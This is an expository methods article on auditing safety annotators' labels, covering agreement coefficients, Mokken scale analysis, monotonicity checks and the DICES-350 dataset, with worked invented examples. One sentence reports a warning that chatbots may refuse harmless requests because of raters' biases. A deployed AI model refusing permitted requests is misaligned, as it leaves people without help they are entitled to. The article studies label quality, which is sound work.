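# Nonparametric item response models for auditing the reliability of safety annotators

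## Severity labels, annotators and the ways to lay out the data

Safety annotators are people who judge how harmful a piece of content is, such as a request to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, a generated image, or a social media comment. AI developers train and test their systems on these judgments, so an annotator's carelessness or personal standard can affect the finished product. Annotators' scores often conflict, so developers need some way to tell which annotators agree on the order of content from least to most harmful.

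Item response theory is a family of statistical methods that psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires. Its nonparametric branch, chiefly the scale analysis that Dutch social scientist Robert Mokken published in 1971, checks whether scores put things in a consistent order. It does this without assuming a particular mathematical curve for each annotator. Below, a *case* is the conversation, text or image being judged, and its *severity* is how harmful it is.

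### Who rates, and on what scale

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of annotator. Trained raters follow detailed written guidelines and label content safe or unsafe. Crowd raters come from a broader population and report their own perception, usually on a graded scale. The image dataset analysed in the paper uses a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Language models now do some of this work too. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found that GPT-4's safety ratings followed the human average more closely than the median human annotator's did.

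Graded scales have become more common because a yes-or-no label loses so much information. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue in *PluriHarms* that binary labels push datasets towards clear extremes and away from the borderline requests on which safety systems are most likely to fail. Their 100 annotators rated 150 prompts on a scale from 0, anchored by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, anchored by a request for help with child trafficking. Five-point scales are more usual. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses one and treats its harm labels as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Some scales give higher scores to safer replies. The four experienced annotators in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) gave completely unsafe replies the lowest score and completely safe ones the highest, so an analyst would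 have to reverse the scores before reading them as severity.

A drawback of a graded scale is that annotators use it differently. Some keep to the two ends and others give most of their ratings in one part of it, so the same number from two annotators may not mean the same severity.

Labels enter an AI system mainly through safety classifiers and reward models. A safety classifier learns from labelled cases to predict the labels of new ones, and a developer can use it to block harmful requests or replies. A reward model learns to give replies numerical scores, often from people's choices between two replies, and the developer trains a language model to produce replies that score well. Either model can learn the annotators' habits along with their judgments. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, found that people's stereotypes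 of a social group predicted how many posts about that group they marked as hateful, and that a trained classifier made errors that reflected similar stereotypes. Mishra and colleagues warn that a chatbot may refuse harmless requests because its training data carried its raters' response biases.

### Severity as an unobserved quantity

A case's severity is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that an analyst infers from things that can be observed. Teachers infer ability in mathematics in the same way, from students' answers to exam questions. For most of the analysis that follows, each case takes the place of a test-taker and each annotator takes the place of a question, so a case "does well" when annotators give it high harm scores.

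A *response function* describes how one annotator reacts to severity. For annotator *j* and score *k*, it is the probability that the annotator gives at least *k* to a case of severity θ:

P(X_j ≥ k | θ)

An annotator who scores from 0 to 3 has three such functions, for scores of at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3. A score of at least 0 is certain, so it needs no function. Each function gives a probability because annotators are inconsistent, and the same annotator may give a 1 today to something they would have given a 2 last week. Parametric models, such as the Rasch model, assume an S-shaped formula for these curves, while Mokken's approach assumes only that they never fall as severity rises.

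The *sum score* of a case is the total of the scores from all its annotators. It is a rough measure of severity, and an analyst who relies on it assumes that it makes sense to add those scores together.

A small invented example will serve for the rest of the analysis. Four annotators have scored eight cases from 0 to 3:

| Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
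| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Annotator A uses the whole scale, and A's scores rise steadily across the cases. B scores each case one point lower than A, or 0 where A also gives 0, and so never gives a 3. C rates every case as either harmless or as harmful as possible, switching between cases 4 and 5. D's scores are erratic, with case 3 getting the top score and case 5 the bottom one. But D gives each score as often as A does, so a supervisor who looked only at how often each annotator used each score could not tell A and D apart.

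The cases are numbered in the order on which A, B and C are compatible. In a real audit, the analyst has to recover that order from the scores.

### What a coherent severity ordering is

A pool of annotators has a *coherent severity ordering* of a set of cases when there is a single ranking of the cases, from least to most harmful, such that for every score *k*, no annotator is less likely to give a score of *k* or more to a case ranked more harmful than to one ranked less harmful.

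The condition concerns probabilities, so an occasional reversal in the actual scores does not violate it. It also allows flat stretches, such as C's four zeros in a row. Even an annotator who gave every case a 0 would satisfy it, because a flat response function never falls, but those scores would contribute nothing to the ranking. An audit therefore needs to measure how well each annotator's scores separate the cases, as well as check that the response functions do not fall.

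Annotators can order cases consistently without giving them identical labels. A and B score most of the cases differently, but they never contradict each other about which of two cases is worse. They differ in *strictness*, the tendency to give higher harm scores than others to the same cases. Real annotators differ widely in strictness. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label the same 3,000 social media comments on immigration as racist or not. The most lenient marked 379 as racist and the strictest 1,575. Those totals don't show whether the ten also disagree about which comments are worse, or only about where to draw the line. In *VetScore* (2026), where students and practitioners scored the potential harm of claims about animal health, a Rasch analysis suggested that annotators differed mostly in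 where they drew the line. Their thresholds differed substantially, but the pattern suggested different uses of the scale more than inconsistent scoring.

The psychometric literature calls strictness "rater severity", but the term does not always mean the same thing. A severe annotator in *VetScore* is more sensitive to harm, whereas a severe rater in *Rating the Raters* (2026) is less likely to call a comment hateful, because that rater has a higher threshold for using the word.

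Coherent labels can still be wrong. Ten annotators who all think a dangerous medical claim is milder than a swear word will rank the two consistently. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review, makes the same point about agreement and reliability indices, which can establish consistency but cannot by themselves establish accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to define for harm. Mishra and colleagues allow two reference points, severity as written guidelines define it and severity as the crowd collectively judges it, and an annotator can follow one while departing from the other. Any finding of coherence is therefore relative to the pool of annotators who produced the labels.

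### Three layouts of the same ratings

*Rating the Raters* describes this kind of measurement as having three components: the objects being measured, the questions asked about them, and the raters who answer. In safety work these are the cases, the harm categories (violence, sexual content, bias and so on) and the annotators. A table has only rows and columns, so the analyst must choose which two components to use for them, and this choice determines what the analysis can find.

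**Cases as test-takers, annotators as questions.** This layout, the main one here and the one in the table above, comes from educational testing. *An Instructional Module on Mokken Scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) puts 365 student essays in the rows and 20 raters in the columns, with scores from 0 to 3 in the cells, then examines each rater as a test designer would examine a question. Applied to safety labels, the layout shows whether each annotator's scores rise with severity, how strict the annotator is, and whether the sum scores give a defensible ranking of the cases. It suits projects in which a few people label many things, such as that of Cucco and colleagues, with ten annotators and 3,000 comments.

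One layout treats cases as test-takers and harm categories as questions. Each column holds the scores for one kind of harm, and the analysis tests whether the categories form a single scale. If they do, a total across categories is meaningful. But if a case's score for bias is unrelated to its score for violence, the total mixes separate quantities and a ranking by "overall harm" is arbitrary. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses this layout with ten components of hate speech, which it combines into one continuous score for each comment. Since annotators supply the scores, its model also includes a separate term for each annotator. A plain two-way table would need either one annotator at a time or an average over several, and an average can hide the disagreements that an audit is meant to find.

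**Annotators as test-takers, cases as questions.** Transposing the first table makes annotators the rows and their strictness the latent variable. A well-behaved case is one that stricter annotators are more likely to score highly. Davani and colleagues used this layout with 857 participants and 56 posts, seven about each of eight social groups, and fitted a separate Rasch model for each group. A test-taker's result is usually called "ability", a term that presumes right answers. Davani and colleagues did not assume there were right answers, and interpreted the result as a tendency to apply the hate label.

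The transposed table helps analysts find odd cases. If lenient annotators flag a conversation that strict ones pass, something about the conversation divides them in a way that strictness can't explain. Analysts can also compute Mokken's scalability coefficient on the transposed table. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) explains that, for yes-or-no data, this coefficient measures how accurately the original columns can be ordered. When those columns are annotators, the order runs from lenient to strict.

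All three layouts concern people's judgments of content. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) instead treats 192 language models as the test-takers and the contents of eight safety benchmarks as the questions.

### A real table: DICES-350

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per conversation from a changing set of raters, so each rater sees only some of the conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had every rater in a pool from the United States judge the same 350 conversations, much as every student in a school exam answers the same questions. Each conversation had at most five turns, in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and the raters judged the chatbot's last reply. The raters were paid contractors, according to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García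 and colleagues, 2023).

Publications report different numbers of raters. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 and removed 19 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters and 36,400 overall ratings. *GRASP* (2023) gives 123 raters in its description and 104 in its data table, while Movva and colleagues give 112. The correct figure for the filtered table is 104. Because the most obviously bad raters have already been removed, an audit of these 104 should find fewer bad annotators than an audit of an unfiltered pool.

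Each rater answered 16 safety questions in five areas: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of content policy. The possible answers were No (safe), Yes (unsafe) and Unsure. The rater's overall label is "unsafe" if any answer is Yes. If there is no Yes but at least one Unsure, the label is "unsure". Otherwise it is "safe". Just over 60% of the overall labels are safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

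This rule matters for anyone who wants to estimate severity from the data, because one rater's overall label records whether that rater saw any problem and gives little information about how bad it was. Two raters can also agree on "unsafe" for unrelated reasons, one because of a stereotype and the other because of a false claim. Finer estimates of severity require pooling labels from many raters.

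Pooling ratings requires numbers, so Homan and colleagues code safe as 0, unsure as 1 and unsafe as 2, which they describe as convenient. The coding assumes that "unsure" sits between the other two in severity. That may be true, but a rater may also choose Unsure because the topic is unfamiliar or the question is unclear, and then the middle score measures confusion. Homan and colleagues describe one exchange about a "lynching tree" that 35 of the 104 raters called safe, 61 called unsafe and 8 were unsure about. Under their coding, its sum score is 130 out of a possible 208, or 62.5%. Treating the unsure answers as missing gives 122 out of 192, or 63.5%, so the assumption hardly changes this conversation's score. It could matter much more for an individual annotator who often answers Unsure, and a careful audit would calculate the scores both ways.

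DICES-350 also contains a safety label for every conversation from a trust and safety expert, checked by five others. The expert label differs from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations: in 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. This pattern would be expected if the experts were simply stricter, but majority labels alone cannot rule out that the experts and the crowd also rank the conversations differently.

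## What agreement coefficients measure and what they miss

Researchers who report on the quality of safety labels usually give an agreement coefficient, which measures how much annotators agree after correcting for the matches expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Coefficients differ in how they define agreement and chance, so they can produce very different values for the same annotators.

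### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases that two annotators labeled the same way. It is hard to compare across projects. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people who label at random will agree half the time with two equally likely labels, but only a third of the time with three. They will also agree more often when one label is much more common than the rest.

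Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, removes the expected matches:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is exact agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator assigned labels in their usual proportions without looking at the cases. If one annotator calls 40% of cases unsafe and the other 30%, they would both say "unsafe" 12% of the time and both say "safe" 42% of the time, so P_e is 0.54. If they actually agree on 70% of cases, kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

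This version treats a 0 against a 3 as no worse than a 0 against a 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared difference between the two scores:

κ_w = 1 − Σ (c − k)² O_ck / Σ (c − k)² E_ck

Here O_ck is the share of cases that got a *c* from the first annotator and a *k* from the second, and E_ck is the share expected if their scores were unrelated. Squaring the differences assumes that all steps on the scale are the same size, which is doubtful for harm scores.

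Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two scores for the same case. D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the table, regardless of case or annotator. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a different measure of disagreement for each type of data. For nominal data, which have no order, any mismatch counts as 1. For interval data, the disagreement is the squared difference between the two scores. For ordinal data, it depends on how many scores in the table lie between the two.

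Kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools everyone's labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa penalises annotators for having similar label frequencies. Two annotators who differ in strictness have lower expected agreement, so the same number of matches gives them a higher kappa. Because of the different baselines, kappa and alpha generally differ even for two annotators with nominal labels and no missing data, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls them equivalent in that case.

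### Why A and B get such different verdicts

In the invented table, B usually scores one point below A, and they match on two of the eight cases, so exact agreement is 0.25. A uses each of the four scores a quarter of the time. B gives a 0 half the time, a 1 a quarter of the time, a 2 a quarter of the time, and never a 3. The agreement expected by chance is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0, which is 0.25. Kappa is therefore 0, and a supervisor who saw only that figure might think B was guessing.

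Quadratic weighted kappa is much higher. A and B are one point apart on six of the eight cases, so their average squared difference is 0.75. If their scores were unrelated, it would be 2.5, and 1 − 0.75 / 2.5 gives 0.70. Interval alpha compares the same 0.75 with the pooled baseline of 2.37, which gives about 0.68. The pooled baseline is lower mainly because it includes less of the gap in strictness between A and B.

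Neither figure reaches 1, although A and B never contradict each other about which of two cases is worse. Most of the shortfall comes from their difference in strictness. A's average score is 1.5 and B's is 0.75, and the square of that gap accounts for 0.5625 of the mean squared difference of 0.75. The rest arises because B cannot score the first two cases below 0.

Comparing A with other annotators shows that these numbers are only loosely related to order. D is the erratic annotator from the table, and E is a new annotator who scores the eight cases 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3.

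| Pair | Exact agreement | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa | Interval alpha | Pairs of cases put in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 8 |
| A and E | 0.25 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3 |

Unweighted kappa wrongly ranks D as a closer match to A than B is, because D happens to give A's exact score four times. The weighted measures correct this but can't distinguish B from E. Both differ from A by one point on six cases, but E is above A on three of them and below on the other three, which reverses the order of cases 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. A developer who needs a ranking of cases should therefore prefer B, but the agreement figures don't show this. Quadratic weighted kappa is algebraically related to Mokken's scalability coefficient, but the two treat strictness differently.

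### When almost every case is safe

Unsafe content is rare in many datasets, and this can make kappa low even when annotators agree on most cases. This is the prevalence problem, sometimes called the kappa paradox. Suppose two annotators label 100 cases. Both call 90 of them safe, and each calls five cases unsafe that the other calls safe. They agree on 90% of cases. But each labels 95% of cases safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is about −0.05. If they had both called 45 cases safe and 45 unsafe, and each had called five of the other ten unsafe that the other called safe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

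Kappa depends on how often each annotator uses each label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that uses social media commentary to track AI harms, reports an extreme case. Two annotators checked samples from each stage of the study's pipeline, and kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one of them gave every instance the same label. Kappa is zero in these subsets because observed and expected agreement both equal the share of instances to which the other annotator gave that label.

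Gwet's AC1, from 2001, is a response to this problem. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) writes as:

P_e = Σ p_k (1 − p_k) / (q − 1)

Here *q* is the number of labels and p_k is the share of all ratings that use label *k*. With two labels, expected agreement is highest, at 0.5, when they are equally common, and it falls towards zero as the share of one label approaches 1. In the example with 90 safe cases, expected agreement is only 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. A weighted version, AC2, handles graded scales.

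The gap can be just as wide in real data. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two people coded 1,482 posts for ten themes, some of them very rare. They agreed on 94.9% of the labels on average, and AC1 averaged 0.93, but kappa and alpha were both around 0.51. The paper treats AC1 as the better guide to reliability for rare themes.

That is debatable for safety labels. The two annotators in the example never agreed that a case was unsafe, which a developer collecting examples of harm would want to know. Now suppose that they had both called five of the 90 cases they agreed were safe unsafe instead. Exact agreement would stay at 90% and kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.44, but AC1 would fall from 0.89 to 0.88. So AC1 can fall slightly when annotators start to agree about harm. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 is not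 a direct substitute for kappa because it is based on a different model.

Raw agreement has the same weakness. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), which had experts evaluate synthetic counselling sessions, dropped alpha for its safety ratings because unsafe sessions were rare, and instead reported that annotators agreed on 91% of sessions. Annotators could reach that figure without agreeing on which sessions were unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and exact agreement together, which is safer. For a rare harm, it also helps to report how often a second annotator calls a case unsafe when the first one does.

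### What recent safety datasets report

Agreement on graded harm can be very low, even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health prompts. They used five-point scales with detailed descriptions, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Alpha was −0.001 for the severity of potential harm, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.058 to 0.053. It was −0.203 for "boundaries", defined as how well the response made clear the limits of an AI system.

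Jafari and colleagues describe the second figure as disagreement worse than chance, in which one rater's high scores went with others' low ones. But a difference in strictness alone can push alpha far below zero, so the figure needn't mean the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. If one annotator gave every case a 2 and another gave every case a 4, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any case above another. The psychiatrists differed largely in strictness. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. When A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. In interviews, C reported giving high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

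The near-zero alpha for harm severity is harder to interpret because the coefficient doesn't separate the possible causes of low agreement. Rater C's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, the highest of the three raters, so there was little variation for the other raters to match. The prevalence problem may therefore explain part of the low alpha. Differences in strictness and real disagreement about which responses were worse may explain the rest.

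*Activating the Annotator* reports ordinal alphas on a five-point harm scale of 0.066 for annotators who first discussed their own experience with a chatbot and 0.111 for a comparison group who did not. The researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds would be likely to read differently, and they warn against treating such low values as estimates of reliability. Only the comparison between the two groups is informative, since both rated the same posts.

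Annotators agree much more on some safety labels. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts marked which steps in an AI agent's work were harmful and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators and, like alpha, uses a pooled baseline. The experts had clear guidelines, training and a narrow yes-or-no question. Training alone doesn't explain the higher agreement, because the psychiatrists had a calibration session too. It is probably easier to agree on whether an action is harmful than on how much harm a piece of advice might do.

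Agreement on graded scales can also be low when raters are judging something other than harm. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examined ratings of AI-written news summaries on seven-point scales. For factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.50. For coherence, kappa was 0.31. The paper attributes the low kappas to skewed scores, as most raters gave many 7s.

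### Where 0.667 and 0.800 come from

By convention, an alpha of at least 0.800 is good, one between 0.667 and 0.800 is acceptable for tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. Jafari and colleagues use the 0.667 threshold, and all eight of their scales fall well below it.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 rule to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Content analysts coded two variables by hand and looked for a correlation between them. Krippendorff observed that these correlations tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Computational linguists later adopted the rule and also applied it to kappa, though they mostly used their labels to train classifiers.

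When labels are used to train and test a classifier, the type of disagreement matters more than its amount. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 cases with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted cases and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore many of them even at low kappas, and it scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so testing against the corrupted labels overstated its performance. This happened only at kappas below about 0.55 when the relationship to be learned was very strong, but it could happen even above 0.8 when the relationship was weak.

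An annotator who habitually marks harmless requests as unsafe would introduce this kind of pattern. It can be present when the agreement coefficient is high and absent when the coefficient is low.

Comparing alpha with a cut-off is also less exact than it looks, because alpha depends on the choice of difference measure and is subject to sampling error. Krippendorff works through a small table of ratings that has an alpha of 0.743 as nominal data, 0.815 as ordinal data and 0.849 as interval data, so it passes 0.800 only as ordinal or interval data. In an example of sampling error from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how competitive a political candidate seemed in 40 newspaper articles. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated probability that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1%, and the probability that it was below 0.80 was about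 95%.

A fixed pass mark is even harder to defend for subjective harm labels. Many datasets now deliberately include borderline cases, which lowers agreement even when annotators are just as careful. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and judge agreement against what repeated rounds of annotation achieve. Reliability also depends on whether a developer uses one person's label or an average. In the psychiatrists' ratings, differences between the responses accounted for about 27% of the variation in a single rater's scores and about 53% of the variation in the average of all three raters' scores, which is still modest.

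The cut-offs make most sense where written guidelines are supposed to settle the answer and one annotator's label is used directly. Even there, they test only whether annotators are interchangeable. The pairs A-B and A-E both pass the lower cut-off and fail the upper one.

### Strictness, missing ratings and the single figure

Sometimes a developer needs annotators to be interchangeable. Suppose a company blocks every case with a harm score of 2 or more. A's scores would block cases 5 to 8, while B's would block only cases 7 and 8. If the company assigns each case to one annotator, whether cases 5 and 6 are blocked depends on who scores them. A and B would pass a check on ordering, but alpha and weighted kappa fall as the gap in strictness grows. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that differences in strictness can also distort comparisons between AI systems, since two equally good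 systems will get different scores if one is assigned harsher raters.

Alpha also handles missing ratings, which is useful because most safety projects have incomplete rating tables. The analyst compares every pair of scores that a case received and weights the pairs so that each score counts once. A case with only one score drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. In the newspaper example, the five raters supplied 159 of 200 possible ratings, and alpha used every rating whose case had at least one other.

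A pool-wide coefficient cannot show which annotator is responsible for a poor result, or what caused it. Artstein, in a chapter on annotation, notes that overall coefficients can mask differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items. They can also mask differences between demographic groups, which Aroyo and colleagues found in DICES-350.

Interval alpha for the four annotators in the invented table is 0.44, but this doesn't show which annotator lowers it. An analyst can find out by recalculating alpha with one annotator left out at a time, a technique that Reidsma and Carletta credit to Krippendorff. Leaving out D raises alpha to 0.74, while leaving out any one of the other three lowers it. This identifies D, but in a different pool the same method would make B look like the problem. If the pool consisted of B and two annotators who scored exactly as A does, leaving out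 B would raise alpha to 1, even though B's scores put no two cases in the wrong order.

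## Monotonicity: does an annotator's score rise with severity?

Mokken's approach tests whether each annotator's scores tend to rise, or at least never fall, as cases get worse, so it does not penalise lenient annotators such as B. The test is part of the monotone homogeneity model, which also specifies when a developer can rank cases by adding up their harm scores.

### The three assumptions

*Assumptions and Properties of Two-Level Nonparametric Item Response Theory Models* (Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark, 2025) describes the model in terms of people answering test questions. For safety labels, cases replace the people and annotators replace the questions, so X_j is annotator *j*'s score for a case of severity θ.

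*Unidimensionality* means that θ is a single number, so all the annotators respond to the same quantity, even if some judge it badly. The assumption fails if half of them score mainly for violence and the other half mainly for bias, because each case then has two severities.

*Local independence* means that among cases of equal severity, one annotator's score gives no information about another's:

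P(X_1 = x_1, …, X_J = x_J | θ) = P(X_1 = x_1 | θ) × … × P(X_J = x_J | θ)

Annotators who copy each other violate this. So do annotators who share a reaction to something other than severity, such as swearing.

*Monotonicity* means that none of an annotator's response functions falls as severity θ rises. For binary labels, with 1 for unsafe, each annotator *j* has one response function, P(X_j = 1 | θ). For scores from 0 to *m*, each annotator has *m* of them, P(X_j ≥ k | θ) for every *k* from 1 to *m*, so a scale from 0 to 4 gives four.

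The functions can otherwise have any shape, whether steep, shallow, stepped or flat. Two annotators' functions can also cross, which matters for comparing strictness but not for ordering cases. Koopman and colleagues point out that all the popular parametric models for a single latent variable, including the Rasch and graded response models, are special cases of the monotone homogeneity model, so if it does not fit a set of labels, they do not fit either.

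### What a total score can show

Suppose that the model holds and the labels are binary. Let X₊ be a case's sum score, which is then the number of annotators who called it unsafe. For any two totals *a* < *b*:

E(θ | X₊ = a) ≤ E(θ | X₊ = b)

E stands for the average, so cases that seven of ten annotators flagged are on average at least as severe as cases that four flagged. Psychometricians call this property stochastic ordering by the sum score. It holds even if the annotators differ widely in strictness. A particular case with four flags may still be worse than one with seven.

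With three or more score levels, the model guarantees only a weaker property:

E(θ | X₊ < a) ≤ E(θ | X₊ ≥ a)

If an analyst splits the cases at any total score, the upper group will be at least as severe on average as the lower group. But cases with a total of 13 are not necessarily more severe on average than cases with a total of 12.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that half the cases are mild and half are severe, and that an excitable annotator scores them from 0 to 2. Mild cases get a 0 from this annotator 60% of the time, a 1 10% of the time and a 2 30% of the time. For severe cases the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. Monotonicity holds, because severe cases are more likely than mild ones to get at least a 1 (80% against 40%) and more likely to get a 2 (40% against 30%). However, the annotator gives so many mild cases the top score that a 1 is better evidence of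 severity than a 2. If two such annotators score every case independently, the totals have the same fault:

| Total from the two annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of these cases that are severe | 10% | 57% | 46% | 84% | 64% |

Cases with a total of 4 are less often severe than cases with a total of 3. But wherever the analyst splits the totals into two groups, cases in the higher group are more often severe.

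Serious reversals of this kind seem to be uncommon. Simulations in *Stochastic Ordering Of the Latent Trait by the Sum Score* (van der Ark, 2005) showed that the sum score was safe to use for ordering people under most of the graded models that lack the stronger guarantee. An analyst who does not want to rely on that result can apply the simple test proposed in *A test for using the sum score to obtain a stochastic ordering of subjects* (2015) to their own data, or use a model that gives the stronger guarantee. According to *An isotonic partial credit model for ordering subjects* (2012), only the partial credit model, a graded relative of the Rasch model, and its special cases give this guarantee, and the partial credit model puts very restrictive conditions on the data.

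All of this applies to averages of harm scores from 0 to 4 when every annotator scores every case, because the average is then the sum score divided by the number of annotators and gives the same order. A developer who treats every case with an average of 2 or more as harmful is making a single cut, which the weaker guarantee supports. Ranking a case with an average of 2.3 above one with 2.1 goes beyond that guarantee, although the simulations suggest that this is usually reasonable. Neither result implies that a 4 is twice as harmful as a 2. If different annotators score different cases, the guarantee no longer holds even for a single cut, because strict annotators can give a mild case a high average.

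### The check, step by step

Nobody can observe severity, so the analyst needs a stand-in for it. For annotator *j*, this is the rest score, the sum of all the other annotators' scores for the case:

R_j = Σ X_i, over all annotators i other than j

Junker and Sijtsma (2000), in *Latent and manifest monotonicity in item response models*, show that for some well-behaved binary questions, plotting against the full total instead of the rest score can produce false decreases, which become worse as the test gets longer. With binary labels and the rest score, the model rules out such decreases, apart from sampling error.

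There may be few cases with the same rest score, so the analyst merges neighbouring values into groups. The R package mokken does this automatically. Van der Ark's manual page, *Check of Monotonicity*, gives the default minimum group size as a tenth of the cases when there are 500 or more, and a fifth when there are 250 to 499. With fewer than 250, the minimum is a third of the cases or 50, whichever is larger. For the 350 conversations in DICES-350 the minimum is therefore 70, which allows at most five groups. The 150 prompts in *PluriHarms* would allow at most three. Ties can reduce the number of groups further, because cases with the same rest score stay together.

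For each group, the analyst then calculates the share of cases to which the annotator gave at least a 1, at least a 2 and so on, and plots these shares from the lowest group to the highest. Wind also plots the annotator's average score in each group and suggests adding confidence intervals. Any decrease is a possible violation of monotonicity, though by default mokken does not report decreases smaller than 0.03.

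Larger decreases are tested with a one-sided z-test. The null hypothesis is that the true shares in the two groups are equal, and the alternative is that the share is lower in the group with the higher rest scores. With 70 cases in each group, an ordinary comparison of two proportions is significant at the 5% level if the annotator flags 40 cases in the lower group and 30 in the higher one, a fall from 57% to 43%. Wind describes tests between neighbouring groups. Crișan, Tendeiro and Meijer (2021), in *The Crit coefficient in Mokken scale analysis*, compare every pair of groups, which can also detect a gradual decline across several groups.

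The invented table of eight cases is far too small for a test but large enough to show the arithmetic. With two groups of four cases, the shares change as follows from the group with lower rest scores to the group with higher ones:

| Annotator | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.50 |
| B | 0 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0 |
| C | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
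| D | 0.75 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.25 |

No share falls, so all four annotators pass, including the erratic D. D also makes C's results less clear, because D's scores count towards C's rest scores. D's scores for cases 3 and 5 moved case 5 into C's lower group and case 3 into the upper one. If the analyst had not merged any rest scores, C's score would have appeared to drop from 3 to 0 between those two cases, entirely because of D. One erratic annotator has much less influence in a pool of 104.

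Wide groups hide local dips, but narrow ones leave too few cases to test. Kernel smoothing, an alternative that Wind mentions, uses no groups. At each rest score, the analyst averages the annotator's labels, giving more weight to cases with similar rest scores, which produces a continuous curve. The analyst still has to choose how fast the weights decline, and a slow decline can also hide dips.

### Annotators who pass without being useful

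An annotator who answers at random has a flat response function, which satisfies monotonicity. Some random annotators will still fail the check by chance, because sampling error makes the observed shares vary. Five groups form ten pairs, and each comparison has about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true function is flat, so there is an average of half a false alarm per score level. False alarms tend to occur together because one unusually low share can cause several, so most random annotators will have none.

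An annotator who calls everything safe always passes the monotonicity check, because all the shares are zero. The check could not have found the raters who were removed from DICES-350 for giving every conversation the same label.

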